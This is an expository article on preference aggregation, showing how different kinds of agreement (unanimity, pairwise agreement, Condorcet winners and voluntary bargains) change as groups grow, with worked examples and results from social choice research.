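# Aggregating preferences in very large groups, and why agreement falls with size

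## What it means for a group to agree, and how its size can matter

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what many individuals want into one decision or one ranking of the options. Voters, juries and legislatures face it, as do users of a cryptocurrency who must settle on one version of its software, and companies that want an AI system to act on values drawn from many people. Social choice theory, the field that studies the problem, goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's writing in the 1780s and took its modern form after the economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem in 1951.

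Some kinds of agreement fall as a group grows, almost as a matter of arithmetic. Others stay the same, and some can rise, although people often take it for granted that agreement gets harder with size.

### Three people, three options and a cycle

A group has n members, who face m options. Each member ranks the options from best to worst, and the list of all these rankings is the group's preference profile. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one group choice or one group ranking. The obvious candidate is majority voting on each pair of options, and Condorcet found that it can break down with only three people:

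- Person 1 ranks A first, then B, then C.
- Person 2 ranks B first, then C, then A.
- Person 3 ranks C first, then A, then B.

In a group of three, persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is called a majority cycle, because the majority preferences run in a circle and give no consistent ranking, even though each member has one.

The three could still reach a decision by voting on one pair and then putting the winner up against the remaining option. If they start with A against B, the final winner is C. If they start with B against C, it is A, and if they start with A against C, it is B. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result by holding a favourite back until last. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place among three options and one for a second, leaves all three options tied on three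 points each.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could avoid this sort of trouble. Rather than test rules one at a time, he wrote down what a decent rule should do and asked which rules do it. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, his conditions come to this:

- The rule works for every profile that the members could turn out to have. With three people, three options and ties allowed, that already means 2,197 profiles.
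- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences the group ranking follows whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two. This is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

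Arrow proved that no rule meets all five once there are more than two options. With only two options, majority voting meets them all.

The theorem holds for any finite group of two or more people, and a standard proof shows how little the number matters. A set of members is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the rest prefer. By the unanimity condition, the whole group is decisive. Now suppose a decisive set is split into two blocs, one ranking the options ABC and the other CAB, while everybody outside the set ranks them BCA. This is the three-person cycle again, with blocs in place of persons. Both blocs prefer A to B, so the group ranks A above B. If the group also ranks A above C, the ABC bloc has prevailed alone, because only its members prefer A to C. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A and therefore above B, which only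 the CAB bloc wants. In either case, one bloc has prevailed against everyone else on one pair of options. The independence and unanimity conditions together imply that it also prevails on every other pair and in every profile, so this smaller set is decisive. Repeating the split shrinks the decisive set until one person is left, who is a dictator.

The proof of Arrow's theorem repeatedly shrinks the set of voters who can decide the outcome, so the group must be finite for the shrinking to end. Apart from that, the proof works the same way for two people as for two hundred million, so the theorem cannot explain why a larger group would agree less than a smaller one. It rules out a procedure that never fails, but does not show how often a given procedure fails. For majority cycles, that frequency is a matter of probability.

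Group size matters in one of the ways around Arrow's theorem. This approach requires the group's strict preferences to be transitive, so that a group that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but it doesn't require the same of ties. Allan Gibbard showed that the rules this allows are all oligarchies. The group strictly prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and any single oligarch can block a strict preference that goes against their own. Making everyone an oligarch removes the unfairness, but it also gives everyone a veto, so the group gets stuck more often as it grows.

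Size does no harm when members' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie along a line, such as the cost of a public project, and each member has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they lie from that point in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such preferences, majority voting always yields a proper ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. This holds for three voters or three million and one, even if their favourites are very different.

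### Four meanings of agreement

A group is in *unanimous agreement* when every member ranks one option above another or every member accepts the same option. *Average pairwise agreement* is the chance that two members picked at random give the same answer. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and it can exist even when members differ a good deal. A group reaches *settlement* when it ends its discussion with one decision, whether or not members' private preferences agree.

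These senses of agreement give different results even in the three-person example. The members are not unanimous about any pair of options, and two members picked at random have a one-in-three chance of agreeing about A and B. There is no Condorcet winner, but the group can still decide quickly if its members accept an order for the votes.

Saying that a group grew can mean three things. It may have added people from the same population (a *larger sample*), added people from populations with different preferences (*wider membership*), or grown in a way that makes it harder for members to hear, persuade or copy one another (*harder interaction*). Real groups often do all three at once. A club that goes from twelve members to a hundred may recruit outside its old neighbourhood, and the number of possible conversations between two members rises from 66 to 4,950.

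The claim that larger groups agree less can be tested only after specifying what counts as agreement and how the group grows. Suppose that 95% of a large population prefers A to B, 5% prefers B to A, and a group is drawn at random. If two members agree when they prefer the same option, average pairwise agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, regardless of the group's size. But the probability that all n members prefer A is 0.95ⁿ, which falls as the group grows.

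| Members | Expected average pairwise agreement | Chance that all prefer A | Chance that a majority prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.905 | 0.857 | 0.993 |
| 12 | 0.905 | 0.540 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.006 | above 0.999 |

Only the group's size changes between the rows. As it grows, the chance of unanimity falls almost to zero, pairwise agreement stays the same, and A becomes more likely to be the Condorcet winner. Unanimity falls even faster with more options and a more evenly divided population. Whether the group of 100 reaches a decision depends on its rules. If a simple majority is enough, it will almost certainly choose A. If every member has a veto and nobody gives way, it will fail to decide more than 99 times in 100.

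The growth described so far comes from taking a larger sample. Widening the membership to include a different population can change the figures even if the group doesn't grow. Suppose the group still has twelve members, but half now come from a second population, in which only 40% prefer A. Across the two populations together, 67.5% prefer A, average pairwise agreement falls from 0.905 to about 0.56, and the chance that twelve random members all prefer A drops from 0.54 to below 0.01. If 99% of the second population preferred A instead, the last two figures would rise. So a study that finds less agreement in a large, mixed group than in a small, homogeneous one has not shown that size contributed to the difference.

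### Measuring how diverse a profile is

With many options, checking whether members give the same answer is a crude test of agreement, since two members may differ only over their sixth and seventh choices. Hashemi and Endriss, in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, describe three families of finer measures. The first counts the distinct rankings among members, the second adds up the distances between every two members' rankings, and the third adds up the distances from members' rankings to a compromise ranking. For distance they mostly use Kendall's tau, the number of pairs of options that two rankings order differently.

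They then drew a million random profiles of 50 voters and five options under impartial culture, where each voter independently picks any ranking with equal probability. As the summed distance between members' rankings rose, majority cycles became more common and Condorcet winners rarer. Every profile had 50 voters, so this effect came from diversity rather than size. Profiles sampled from the course choices of real students in Kraków were less diverse than the random ones, which is a reason not to treat the random results as a forecast for any actual group.

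The link is also only a tendency. In the three-person cycle, any two members disagree about two of the three pairs of options, for a total distance of six. If two people instead rank the options ABC and the third ranks them CBA, the distances between members are zero, three and three, which also total six. But this group has no cycle, and A is its Condorcet winner. Total distance therefore doesn't distinguish a group in which everyone differs a little from one split into opposed camps. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) call the second condition polarization in *A Probabilistic Evaluation Framework for Preference Aggregation Reflecting Group Homogeneity*, and knew of no clear-cut way to separate it from diversity in general for preference profiles.

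Some measures can go wrong more plainly, by falling when more people agree. Jansen and colleagues tested Kendall's W, a long-established index of how closely a set of rankings agrees, on five people ranking five options. Three people share one ranking. When a fourth switches to that ranking, the index falls from 0.592 to 0.584.

A worse problem when comparing groups of different sizes is a measure that changes with n by construction. Summed distance grows because a larger group has more pairs of members. The number of distinct rankings also tends to grow, since three people can hold at most three rankings and a hundred can hold more. Hashemi and Endriss avoid the problem by comparing only profiles of equal size. Even average pairwise agreement can change with n, depending on how it is calculated. One common formula squares the share of members who hold each view and adds up the squares, which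 in effect allows a member to be paired with himself. In the 95% population, this gives an expected 0.937 for a group of three and 0.906 for a group of 100, a decline that comes entirely from the formula. Counting only pairs of different people removes it.

### When there is a right answer

Nobody in the examples so far could be mistaken, since neither preferring A to B nor preferring B to A is an error. Juries, engineers inspecting a bridge and doctors reading a scan can be mistaken, because one of the possible verdicts is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind a family of results that are much more favourable to large groups.

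Condorcet's jury theorem, the oldest of the jury theorems, applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its two conditions: every member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

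When two voters join an odd-sized group that decides by majority, they can change the result only if the group was split by one vote and both newcomers side with the minority. If each voter is more often right than wrong, the newcomers are more likely to correct a wrong result than to overturn a right one, so larger groups do better. If each voter is more often wrong than right, the opposite is true, and larger groups do worse.

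The majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, but the members don't agree more. If each is right 60% of the time, two members picked at random give the same answer 52% of the time, whether the group has three members or 101, and the chance of unanimity still shrinks with size.

The independence condition is hard to meet because jurors hear the same witnesses, even if they vote by secret ballot. If the shared evidence misleads everyone in one case out of ten, even a huge jury will get about one case in ten wrong. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems rejects the conclusion that very large groups become infallible, but defends the more modest one that larger groups tend to be more reliable. But Pivato (2017) proved in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that suitable voting rules still converge on the right answer when voters' errors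 are correlated, provided that the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. This condition can hold in a population where people influence only a few others, but not in one that takes its views from a handful of unreliable sources.

Condorcet's result applies when a group grows by adding equally competent people. Adding less competent people can make the group less accurate. For example, an expert who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, which gives the right answer only 79% of the time. Each person's competence can also fall as the group grows, because discussion may become less fruitful and members who feel that their vote hardly counts may put less effort into it. Pivato found that very large groups can still decide well if this decline is slow enough. If it is not, the best group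 size is finite and may be small.

Many decisions mix fact and preference. A legislature that moves money to hospitals relies on forecasts, which can be wrong, and on priorities, where it is at least disputed whether any standard of correctness exists. In a presidential election, it is often unclear whether voters are judging which candidate would best serve the public good or which would best satisfy what citizens want, and the right answers may differ. The jury theorem does not apply to the vote of someone who is simply expressing a taste, because that voter is answering neither question.

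## How quickly unanimous agreement runs out

Unanimity is the easiest kind of agreement to lose. If preferences are random, the chance that everyone ranks two options the same way halves with each person added. Suppose that n people rank m options independently and at random, as impartial culture assumes. For any two options A and B, each person is equally likely to prefer either one, so the chance that all n prefer A is (1/2)ⁿ. The chance that all n prefer B is the same, so the probability of unanimity is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is one half for two people.

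There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m options, so the expected number of pairs on which everyone agrees is m(m − 1)/2 × 2¹⁻ⁿ. This holds even though the pairs are not independent (anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C), because expected values add whether or not events are independent.

| People | Agreed pairs among 10 options (45 pairs) | Agreed pairs among 1,000 options (499,500 pairs) |
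|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5 | 249,750 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 31,219 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 976 |
| 20 | below 0.0001 | 0.95 |
| 30 | below 0.000001 | 0.0009 |

Adding options hardly helps preserve unanimous agreement. Doubling the number of options roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but adding two people cancels the effect of this increase. With m options and n people, the last agreed pair tends to disappear when n is near 2 log₂ m, or about 20 people for 1,000 options. *Random high-dimensional orders* (1995) proves that this threshold is sharp. As m grows, the chance that at least one agreed pair survives goes to zero if n exceeds the threshold by a margin that keeps growing, and to one if n falls short by a margin that keeps growing.

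### Lists that everyone ranks the same way

Everyone in a group may put A above B, and C above D, without agreeing about A and C. The pairs they agree on form a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves the rest unranked. Peter Winkler began the study of random partial orders of this kind in *Random orders* (1985), where he took several independent random rankings and kept only the comparisons they all shared. A group that wanted more than scattered pairs would look for the longest list of options that all its members rank in the same order, even if some members place other options in between.

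Counting limits how long a list of options n people are likely to rank in the same order if their rankings are random and independent. There are fewer than mᵏ ordered lists of k options chosen from m. One person's ranking matches a given list with probability 1/k!, and all n rankings match it with probability (1/k!)ⁿ, so the expected number of shared lists of length k is less than mᵏ/(k!)ⁿ. Because k! is larger than (k/e)ᵏ, where e is about 2.718, this number becomes tiny once k is well above e × m^(1/n).

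Bollobás and Winkler (1988), in *The longest chain among random points in Euclidean space*, proved that the longest shared list grows in this way, as a constant times m^(1/n). The constant depends on n, staying below e but approaching it as n increases. Their theorem is about points in a cube, but it applies to preferences if each person gives each option a random score between 0 and 1, and an option's n scores are used as its coordinates. One option is then unanimously preferred to another exactly when all its coordinates are larger.

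For two people the constant is 2. *A Note on the Expected Length of the Longest Common Subsequences* (Houdré and Xu, 2017) adds that the average length is at most 2√m for every m, and that only one of the two people has to rank at random; the other's ranking can follow any pattern. For three people, Bollobás and Winkler's lower bound is about 1.85. *On increasing sequences formed by points from a random finite subset* (Pittel, 2026) has since brought the upper bound below e by an amount that depends on n. The best numerical values come from simulations in *On the Height of a Random Set of Points* (Breimer, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001), which give estimates of about 2.36 for three people, 2.52 for four, 2.59 for five and 2.61 for six.

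With 1,000 options, two people share a list of at most 63 on average, and for three people the formula gives about 24. For six it gives eight, which is too high because the constants describe the limit as m goes to infinity, and Breimer and colleagues found that simulated values approach them slowly from below. The direct count is more useful here. It gives six people an average of 0.06 shared lists of seven options, so their longest shared list will rarely exceed six. Ten people have about 16 shared lists of three on average, but the chance that they share a list of four is below 2%.

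Pittel cites a theorem by Graham Brightwell on the largest set of options in which people disagree about the order of every pair. With n people and m options, the size of this set grows like m^(1 − 1/n). For ten people that is m^0.9, so the set grows almost as fast as the full list.

### When nearly everyone agrees

Real preferences can lean towards one option, whereas impartial culture assumes that each person is equally likely to prefer A or B. If each of n people independently prefers A to B with probability p, the chance of unanimity is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is lowest, at 2¹⁻ⁿ, when p is one half, so impartial culture is the worst case for unanimity among independent voters with the same p.

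A moderate consensus considerably delays the decline in small groups. If each person adopts one common ranking with probability 0.8 and otherwise ranks at random, p is 0.9 for every pair. Ten people ranking ten options then agree unanimously on an average of 15.7 pairs, compared with 0.09 under impartial culture. With fifty people, the average falls to 0.23 pairs.

In a large group, what matters is the expected number of dissenters, d = (1 − p)n. When p is close to 1, the chance of unanimity is about e⁻ᵈ. For a million people this gives:

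| Share of the population that dissents | Expected dissenters | Chance of unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |

An even chance of unanimity requires p to be about 0.9999993. A 95% chance requires about 0.99999995, or one dissenter in every 20 million people. Hardly any poll or ballot could reach that level of agreement, if only because more than one person in 20 million will misread the question or tick the wrong box.

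Two things can stop the chance of unanimity from falling as a group grows. If nobody in a population prefers B to A, a larger sample from it will never include a dissenter, though admitting people from outside that population might. Preferences may also be correlated. If a party line or a shared religion settles everyone's view of a pair of options in one case out of ten, the chance of unanimity cannot fall below 10%, however many people join. The formula pⁿ assumes that each new member's preference is independent of the others', so it describes a crowd of strangers better than a movement that formed around a shared belief.

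### Paying people to agree

A single dissenter can end unanimity, but groups often need everyone only to accept a decision, and those who gain from it can pay those who lose. The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that bargaining always reaches the efficient outcome if it costs nothing and everyone's gains and losses are known. Under these conditions, a proposal whose total gains exceed its total losses should win everyone's consent at any group size, because the winners can pay the losers enough to leave everyone better off.

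This argument fails when people have private information. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each person alone knows what a yes is worth to them and these values are independent of one another. They proved, under very mild conditions, that the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people increases. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that yes is the efficient answer.

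In an invented example, households around a lake consider cleaning it, at a cost of €40 per household. Each values a clean lake at either €100 or nothing, with equal probability, and nobody else can tell which. The average value of €50 exceeds the cost, so a large community should almost always go ahead. But a household that values a clean lake at nothing will veto any charge, so the others must cover the whole cost, about €80 each.

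A household that values the clean-up at €100 can avoid its charge by claiming not to care about the lake. It loses by lying only if its own report stops the clean-up. In a community of 101 households, the chance of that is at most about 8% under any decision rule, which is the chance that the other 100 split evenly. The lie therefore costs the household at most €8 on average, and any procedure that charges more than that on average makes lying worthwhile. Since only half the households pay, the community raises at most €4 per household on average. Each clean-up costs €40 per household, so the community can afford it at most one time in ten.

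| Households | Chance that the clean-up is worth its cost | Highest possible chance that it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 73% | 31% |
| 101 | 98% | 10% |
| 10,001 | above 99.9% | 1% |

A cleverer bargaining procedure would not avoid this limit. Under what economists call the "revelation principle", every bargaining procedure has an equivalent that asks everyone for their valuation, gives nobody a reason to lie and produces the same result. Any limit on what these equivalents can achieve therefore applies to all bargaining procedures.

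Agreement here means settling on a change when everyone has a veto. It collapses as the community grows, even though the distribution of preferences is the same in every row and the case for the clean-up gets stronger. Each person has less influence on the decision, and therefore less reason to be honest.

The theorem doesn't even account for the possibility that real people may veto a good deal in the hope of a better one. It assumes that participants block only proposals that would leave them worse off than the status quo.

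### Correlated neighbours and anonymous procedures

Mailath and Postlewaite's assumption of independent values is strong, because neighbours often have similar tastes and know a good deal about each other. Lehrer and Neeman (2000) relaxed this assumption in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*. In their model, the group chooses a degree of change between zero and one and can move money among its members. Some types of people gain from the change and others lose. A person's type may reveal a lot about the neighbours' types but almost nothing about the group as a whole, which they describe as local correlation with global independence.

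In exchange, the procedure must meet five conditions. It must be anonymous, so that the decision depends on how many people report each type and not on who they are. It must also be consistent, meaning that decisions converge as the group grows, so that a large enough sample of members nearly determines what a still larger group would do. No member can gain by misreporting their type, transfers must need no outside money on average, and payments must not become so extreme that expected utilities are infinite.

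Under these conditions, both the degree of change and each person's payment converge to constants as the group grows. A constant degree of change need not be a problem, since a large group could always adopt a change that is good on average. But constant payments cannot depend on whether a person gains or loses, so the group can no longer direct compensation to the losers. If losers have a veto, everyone's payment has to be high enough to satisfy them, and the group has no money to pay everyone that much. The degree of change must then converge to zero. A large group must therefore either keep the status quo or impose the change on some people against their interests.

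Lehrer and Neeman also worked out a case in which each person gains one unit with probability 3/4 and loses one with probability 1/4, and only immediate neighbours' types are correlated. As the group size n grows, the probability that the change is worth making rises towards one. But if there is a cap on what one person can be made to pay, the probability that a group with vetoes makes the change is at most a constant times 1/√n. The ceiling in the lake example falls at the same rate. Going from 100 members to 10,000 divides either ceiling by ten, which is a much slower fall than the halving with each new person under impartial culture.

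Gary Libecap's case studies of property-rights reforms in the United States provide evidence from outside the model. Both the number of parties and the uncertainty about their gains affected how fast reform came. The most striking case is oil. Several landowners often sit above one oil field, and running the field as a single unit is generally agreed to be more efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not completely unified. This pattern fits the theorem but doesn't isolate the effect it describes, since a field with more owners can also have higher legal costs, more hold-outs and a wider range of interests.

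### What would rescue the bargain

Compulsion is the obvious remedy. If the lake community can tax every household €40, it can clean the lake whenever enough people want it. But the households that don't care about the lake each lose €40, so the group reaches a decision without unanimous acceptance.

Money from outside would also work. As Norman (2002) explains in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, economists have designed charges that lead to an efficient decision and give people no reason to lie about their preferences. These charges can allow voluntary participation or balance the budget, but efficiency is unattainable when both are required. Norman studies a third remedy, excluding people who don't pay. If the community can fence the lake and charge €90 for access, half the households will pay, which raises an average of €45 across all households and covers the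 cost. Norman proved that a fixed fee of this kind is close to the best that a large group can do under voluntary participation. Some benefit is still lost whenever the fee shuts out people who would have enjoyed the lake a little at no extra cost to anyone.

The failure also depends on how costs grow. The lake costs €40 per household, however many households there are. Norman cites work by Martin Hellwig on a project whose total cost stays fixed as more people share it. If the project harms nobody, a large group can provide it efficiently, because the contribution needed from each person shrinks faster than that person's influence on the decision. In the lake example, the most the community can raise grows roughly as €40 × √n. This falls further and further short of a cost of €40 × n, but eventually exceeds any fixed cost. A growing group therefore has the most trouble with proposals that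 require a real sacrifice from each member or leave some members worse off.

The bargain can still succeed completely if preferences are correlated across the whole group. Lehrer and Neeman give the extreme case in which a change is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and each person knows which. The group can ask all its members and fine everybody if the answers conflict. If the others are honest, nobody gains by lying, and the change goes ahead whenever it is good, in a group of any size. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that even slight correlation can be enough. The organiser offers each person a bet on what the others will report, designed to attract only someone who has told the truth. This works only if the organiser knows exactly which beliefs go with which preferences.

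Lehrer and Neeman doubt that such knowledge exists in large groups. They also argue that where polls and a free press inform everyone about public opinion, a person's own taste adds almost nothing to what they believe about the population. That is plausible for an old and much-debated question. It is less plausible for a new proposal that no one has polled, because people's own reactions may be their best evidence of how others will react. The case for impossibility is therefore weaker for such proposals.

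Information about particular people would also help. If public records show which households swim and fish, the community can set charges without relying on what anyone says. It could also ask neighbours about each other, but that would mean giving up anonymity. Lehrer and Neeman accept that their theorem does not cover this, but argue that keeping track of what every member knows about every other would be too burdensome in a large group. They suggest leaving decisions to smaller groups, in which each person's report still influences the outcome. But a small council can decide for a large population only if the people outside it give up their vetoes.

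## Majority voting in very large electorates

Majority rule removes the individual veto that makes unanimity so hard to reach. If 101 people rank A and B at random, they have practically no chance of all preferring the same one, but one of the two always wins a majority. With three or more options, majorities can form a cycle and leave the group without a Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture with three options, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls only slightly as the group grows, from 0.944 for three voters to 0.912 for an infinitely large electorate. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated the second number in 1952.

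### Why the decline stops

Suppose option A faces two contests, one against B and one against C. In each contest, a voter who prefers A counts as +1 and a voter who prefers the rival counts as −1, so A wins if the total is positive. A voter who ranks the three options at random is equally likely to put A first, second or last. The voter's two scores are the same if A is first or last and opposite if A is second, so the correlation between them is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

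The two totals have a correlation of 1/3 in a group of any size, because every voter contributes the same correlation. As the group grows, their joint distribution approaches a normal distribution, or bell curve, by the central limit theorem, since each total is a sum of many independent random quantities. The typical winning margin grows like √n, to about ten votes among 100 voters and 1,000 among a million, but only the signs of the totals decide who wins. For two normal variables with mean zero and a correlation of 1/3, the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. Each of the three options has this chance of winning both its contests, and no two can do so at once, so the probability of a Condorcet winner is three times 0.304, or about 0.912.

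If the three contests were independent coin tosses, the eight possible patterns of victories would be equally likely. Six are rankings and two are cycles, so the probability of a ranking would be only 0.75, as Harrison-Trainor notes in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020). Cycles are rarer than that because each voter has a consistent ranking, and some of this consistency carries over to the majority. But they never disappear under impartial culture. Harrison-Trainor proved that every possible pattern of majority victories keeps a positive probability however large the electorate becomes.

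The probability of a Condorcet winner approaches its limit quickly when the number of voters, n, is odd and slowly when it is even. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, proved that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n when n is odd. With 15 voters and three options, the probability is within 0.006 of its limit. When n is even, a tie can deny an option the strict majority it needs, and the gap shrinks only like 1/√n. For three options and even n, their formula is roughly 0.912 − 1.2/√n. This gives 0.79 for 100 voters, while the probability for 101 voters is 0.913. So among even-sized groups, a Condorcet winner tends to become more likely as the group grows. With three options, two voters have a Condorcet winner only if they share a favourite, which happens one time in three.

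### More options matter more than more voters

Harrison-Trainor collected the probabilities that several researchers had calculated under impartial culture:

| Voters | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options | 7 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.840 | 0.761 |
| 5 | 0.931 | 0.861 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| 15 | 0.918 | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.654 |
| Limit | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.749 | 0.631 |

With three options, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls by 3.2 percentage points as the electorate grows from three voters to infinitely many. Giving the three voters a fourth option lowers it by 5.6 points. For any odd number of voters, adding the fourth option exactly doubles the chance of having no Condorcet winner. Robert May found this relation, and Peter Fishburn proved it in 1973. With ten options, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches 0.511 as the electorate grows.

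A single formula gives the limit for any number of options m:

(m/√π) × ∫ e^(−u²) Φ(u)^(m−1) du

The integral runs over all values of u, and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. One can think of u as an option's luck, meaning how highly this particular electorate happens to rank it. Given u, the option beats each of its m − 1 rivals independently with probability Φ(u). The more rivals there are, the luckier an option must be to beat them all. With 1,000 options, the formula gives a probability of about 1.1%.

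The number of options can also grow while the group stays small, as when a few friends choose a holiday rental from a long list, the example in Sauermann's *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022). She proved that for a fixed odd number of voters n, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls like a constant times m^(−(n−1)/(n+1)) as the number of options m grows, which settled a question that had been open for about fifty years. For three friends, the probability is about 2.78/√m, so they have a 9% chance of a Condorcet winner among 1,000 rentals, and quadrupling the list halves that chance. For five friends, the exponent is 2/3 instead of 1/2, and it approaches one as the group grows. With 1,000 options, an unlimited electorate has about a 1% chance, compared with 9% for three voters, so group size matters a good deal when the options number in the thousands.

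Pittel's *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner* (2025) shows that the probability of a Condorcet winner goes to zero as the numbers of voters and options both grow, provided that the number of voters is much larger than m⁴, where m is the number of options. For 1,000 options, that means far more than a trillion voters. Pittel leaves open whether a weaker condition would suffice. As the number of options grows, the majority ranking also becomes almost certain to contain a cycle somewhere, possibly below a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for human rankings of a language model's responses.

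### When the population leans

Impartial culture assumes a population that is exactly tied on every pair of options. Even a slight preference for one option makes a large difference in a large electorate. If 51% of a population prefers A to B, a random sample of 101 people will have a majority for B about 42% of the time. A sample of 10,001 will have one about 2% of the time, and a sample of a million practically never will. Larger samples are more likely to have the same majorities as the population, whatever those majorities are.

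Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, turned this observation into a theorem for three options. As the sample grows without limit, the probability of a cycle goes to zero unless the population is tied on all three pairs or its own majority preferences form a cycle, possibly one that includes ties. Among the tied populations, impartial culture makes cycles most likely, at 8.8%, so it is the worst case for a large electorate whose population is not cyclic. Tsetlin and colleagues conjectured the same for more than three options but could not prove it.

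Increasing the sample size can have very different effects in different populations, as three examples show. The first population follows a Mallows model, a standard way to represent noisy agreement. ABC is the most common ranking, and a ranking's probability halves with each pair of options that it orders differently from ABC. Two-thirds of these voters prefer A to B. The second population is impartial culture. In the third, voters are split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. The table gives the probability of a Condorcet winner in each population.

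| Voters | Leaning towards ABC | Impartial culture | Split among ABC, BCA and CAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.969 | 0.944 | 0.778 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.913 | below 0.001 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.912 | 0 |

For the leaning population, Caizergues and colleagues showed that the chance that A fails to win shrinks exponentially as voters are added. They describe the general result as an extension of Condorcet's jury theorem in which the common ranking takes the place of the truth. For the cyclic population, Sauermann proved that no population can give a lower probability than the one in the last column, for any odd number of independent voters. This disproved William Gehrlein's earlier claim that balanced preferences such as impartial culture give the lowest probability.

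A small group can also be much more likely to have a cycle than impartial culture suggests, even if the population it is drawn from has a Condorcet winner. Tsetlin and colleagues give a family of examples. Suppose that 50.2% of a population ranks the options ABC, 24.9% ranks them BCA and 24.9% ranks them CAB. About three-quarters of the population prefer A to B and a similar share prefer B to C, so almost any sizeable sample will too. But A leads C by only 50.2% to 49.8%, and a sample in which C comes out ahead has a cycle. These cycles depend on who happens to be drawn, so they become rarer as the sample grows. They occur about 48% of the time with 101 voters, 34% with 10,001 and less than 0.01% with a million.

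There is no such guarantee when an electorate grows by widening its membership. Suppose three towns of equal size merge. Everyone in the first ranks the options ABC, everyone in the second BCA, and everyone in the third CAB. In the merged town, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

### Preferences along a line

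Three parties on a line, Left, Middle and Right, illustrate Black's result that single-peaked preferences rule out cycles in an electorate of any size. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks Middle last, because Middle is always closer to the voter's favourite point than one of the other two. If a majority prefers Left to Middle, every voter in that majority must rank the parties Left, Middle, Right, so Left also beats Right. If a majority prefers Right to Middle, Right beats both other parties for the same reason. If neither happens, no party beats Middle. The number of voters matters only because an even number allows ties. Even then, as *Map of Elections* (2024) notes, there is always at least a weak Condorcet winner, which no rival beats but some may tie.

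Majority voting in a large electorate can avoid cycles without perfect single-peakedness, which is unlikely because every possible ranking of the parties will have a few supporters. If 10% of voters rank the parties by their positions on a line and the other 90% rank them at random, the random votes largely cancel out. A 60 to 40 lead among the structured voters becomes a 51 to 49 lead overall, which is enough to decide the outcome among a million voters but not among a hundred. Random rankings therefore do less harm as the electorate grows. A second large bloc with a different structure can still produce a cycle, because its votes do not cancel out.

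### The 64% rule

Options often differ in more than one way. A budget, for example, sets both how much to tax and how to spend the money. With two or more dimensions, unlike with one, majority preferences can cycle even if every voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's ideal. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a Condorcet winner then generally exists only if voters' ideal points are arranged symmetrically around a single point. Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that without such symmetry, a series of majority votes can typically lead from any option to any other, so whoever sets the agenda has great power.

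In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff asked how large the required majority must be to prevent this. They represented each option as a point in a space with any number of dimensions and assumed that every voter has an ideal point and prefers the option closer to it. They also assumed that the ideal points fill a convex region, one without holes or dents, and that their density is concave, so the density halfway between two places is at least the average of the densities at those places. This excludes an electorate split into distant camps with few people between them. Under these assumptions, no option can win more than 1 − 1/e of the vote, or about 63.2%, against the average of all the ideal points.

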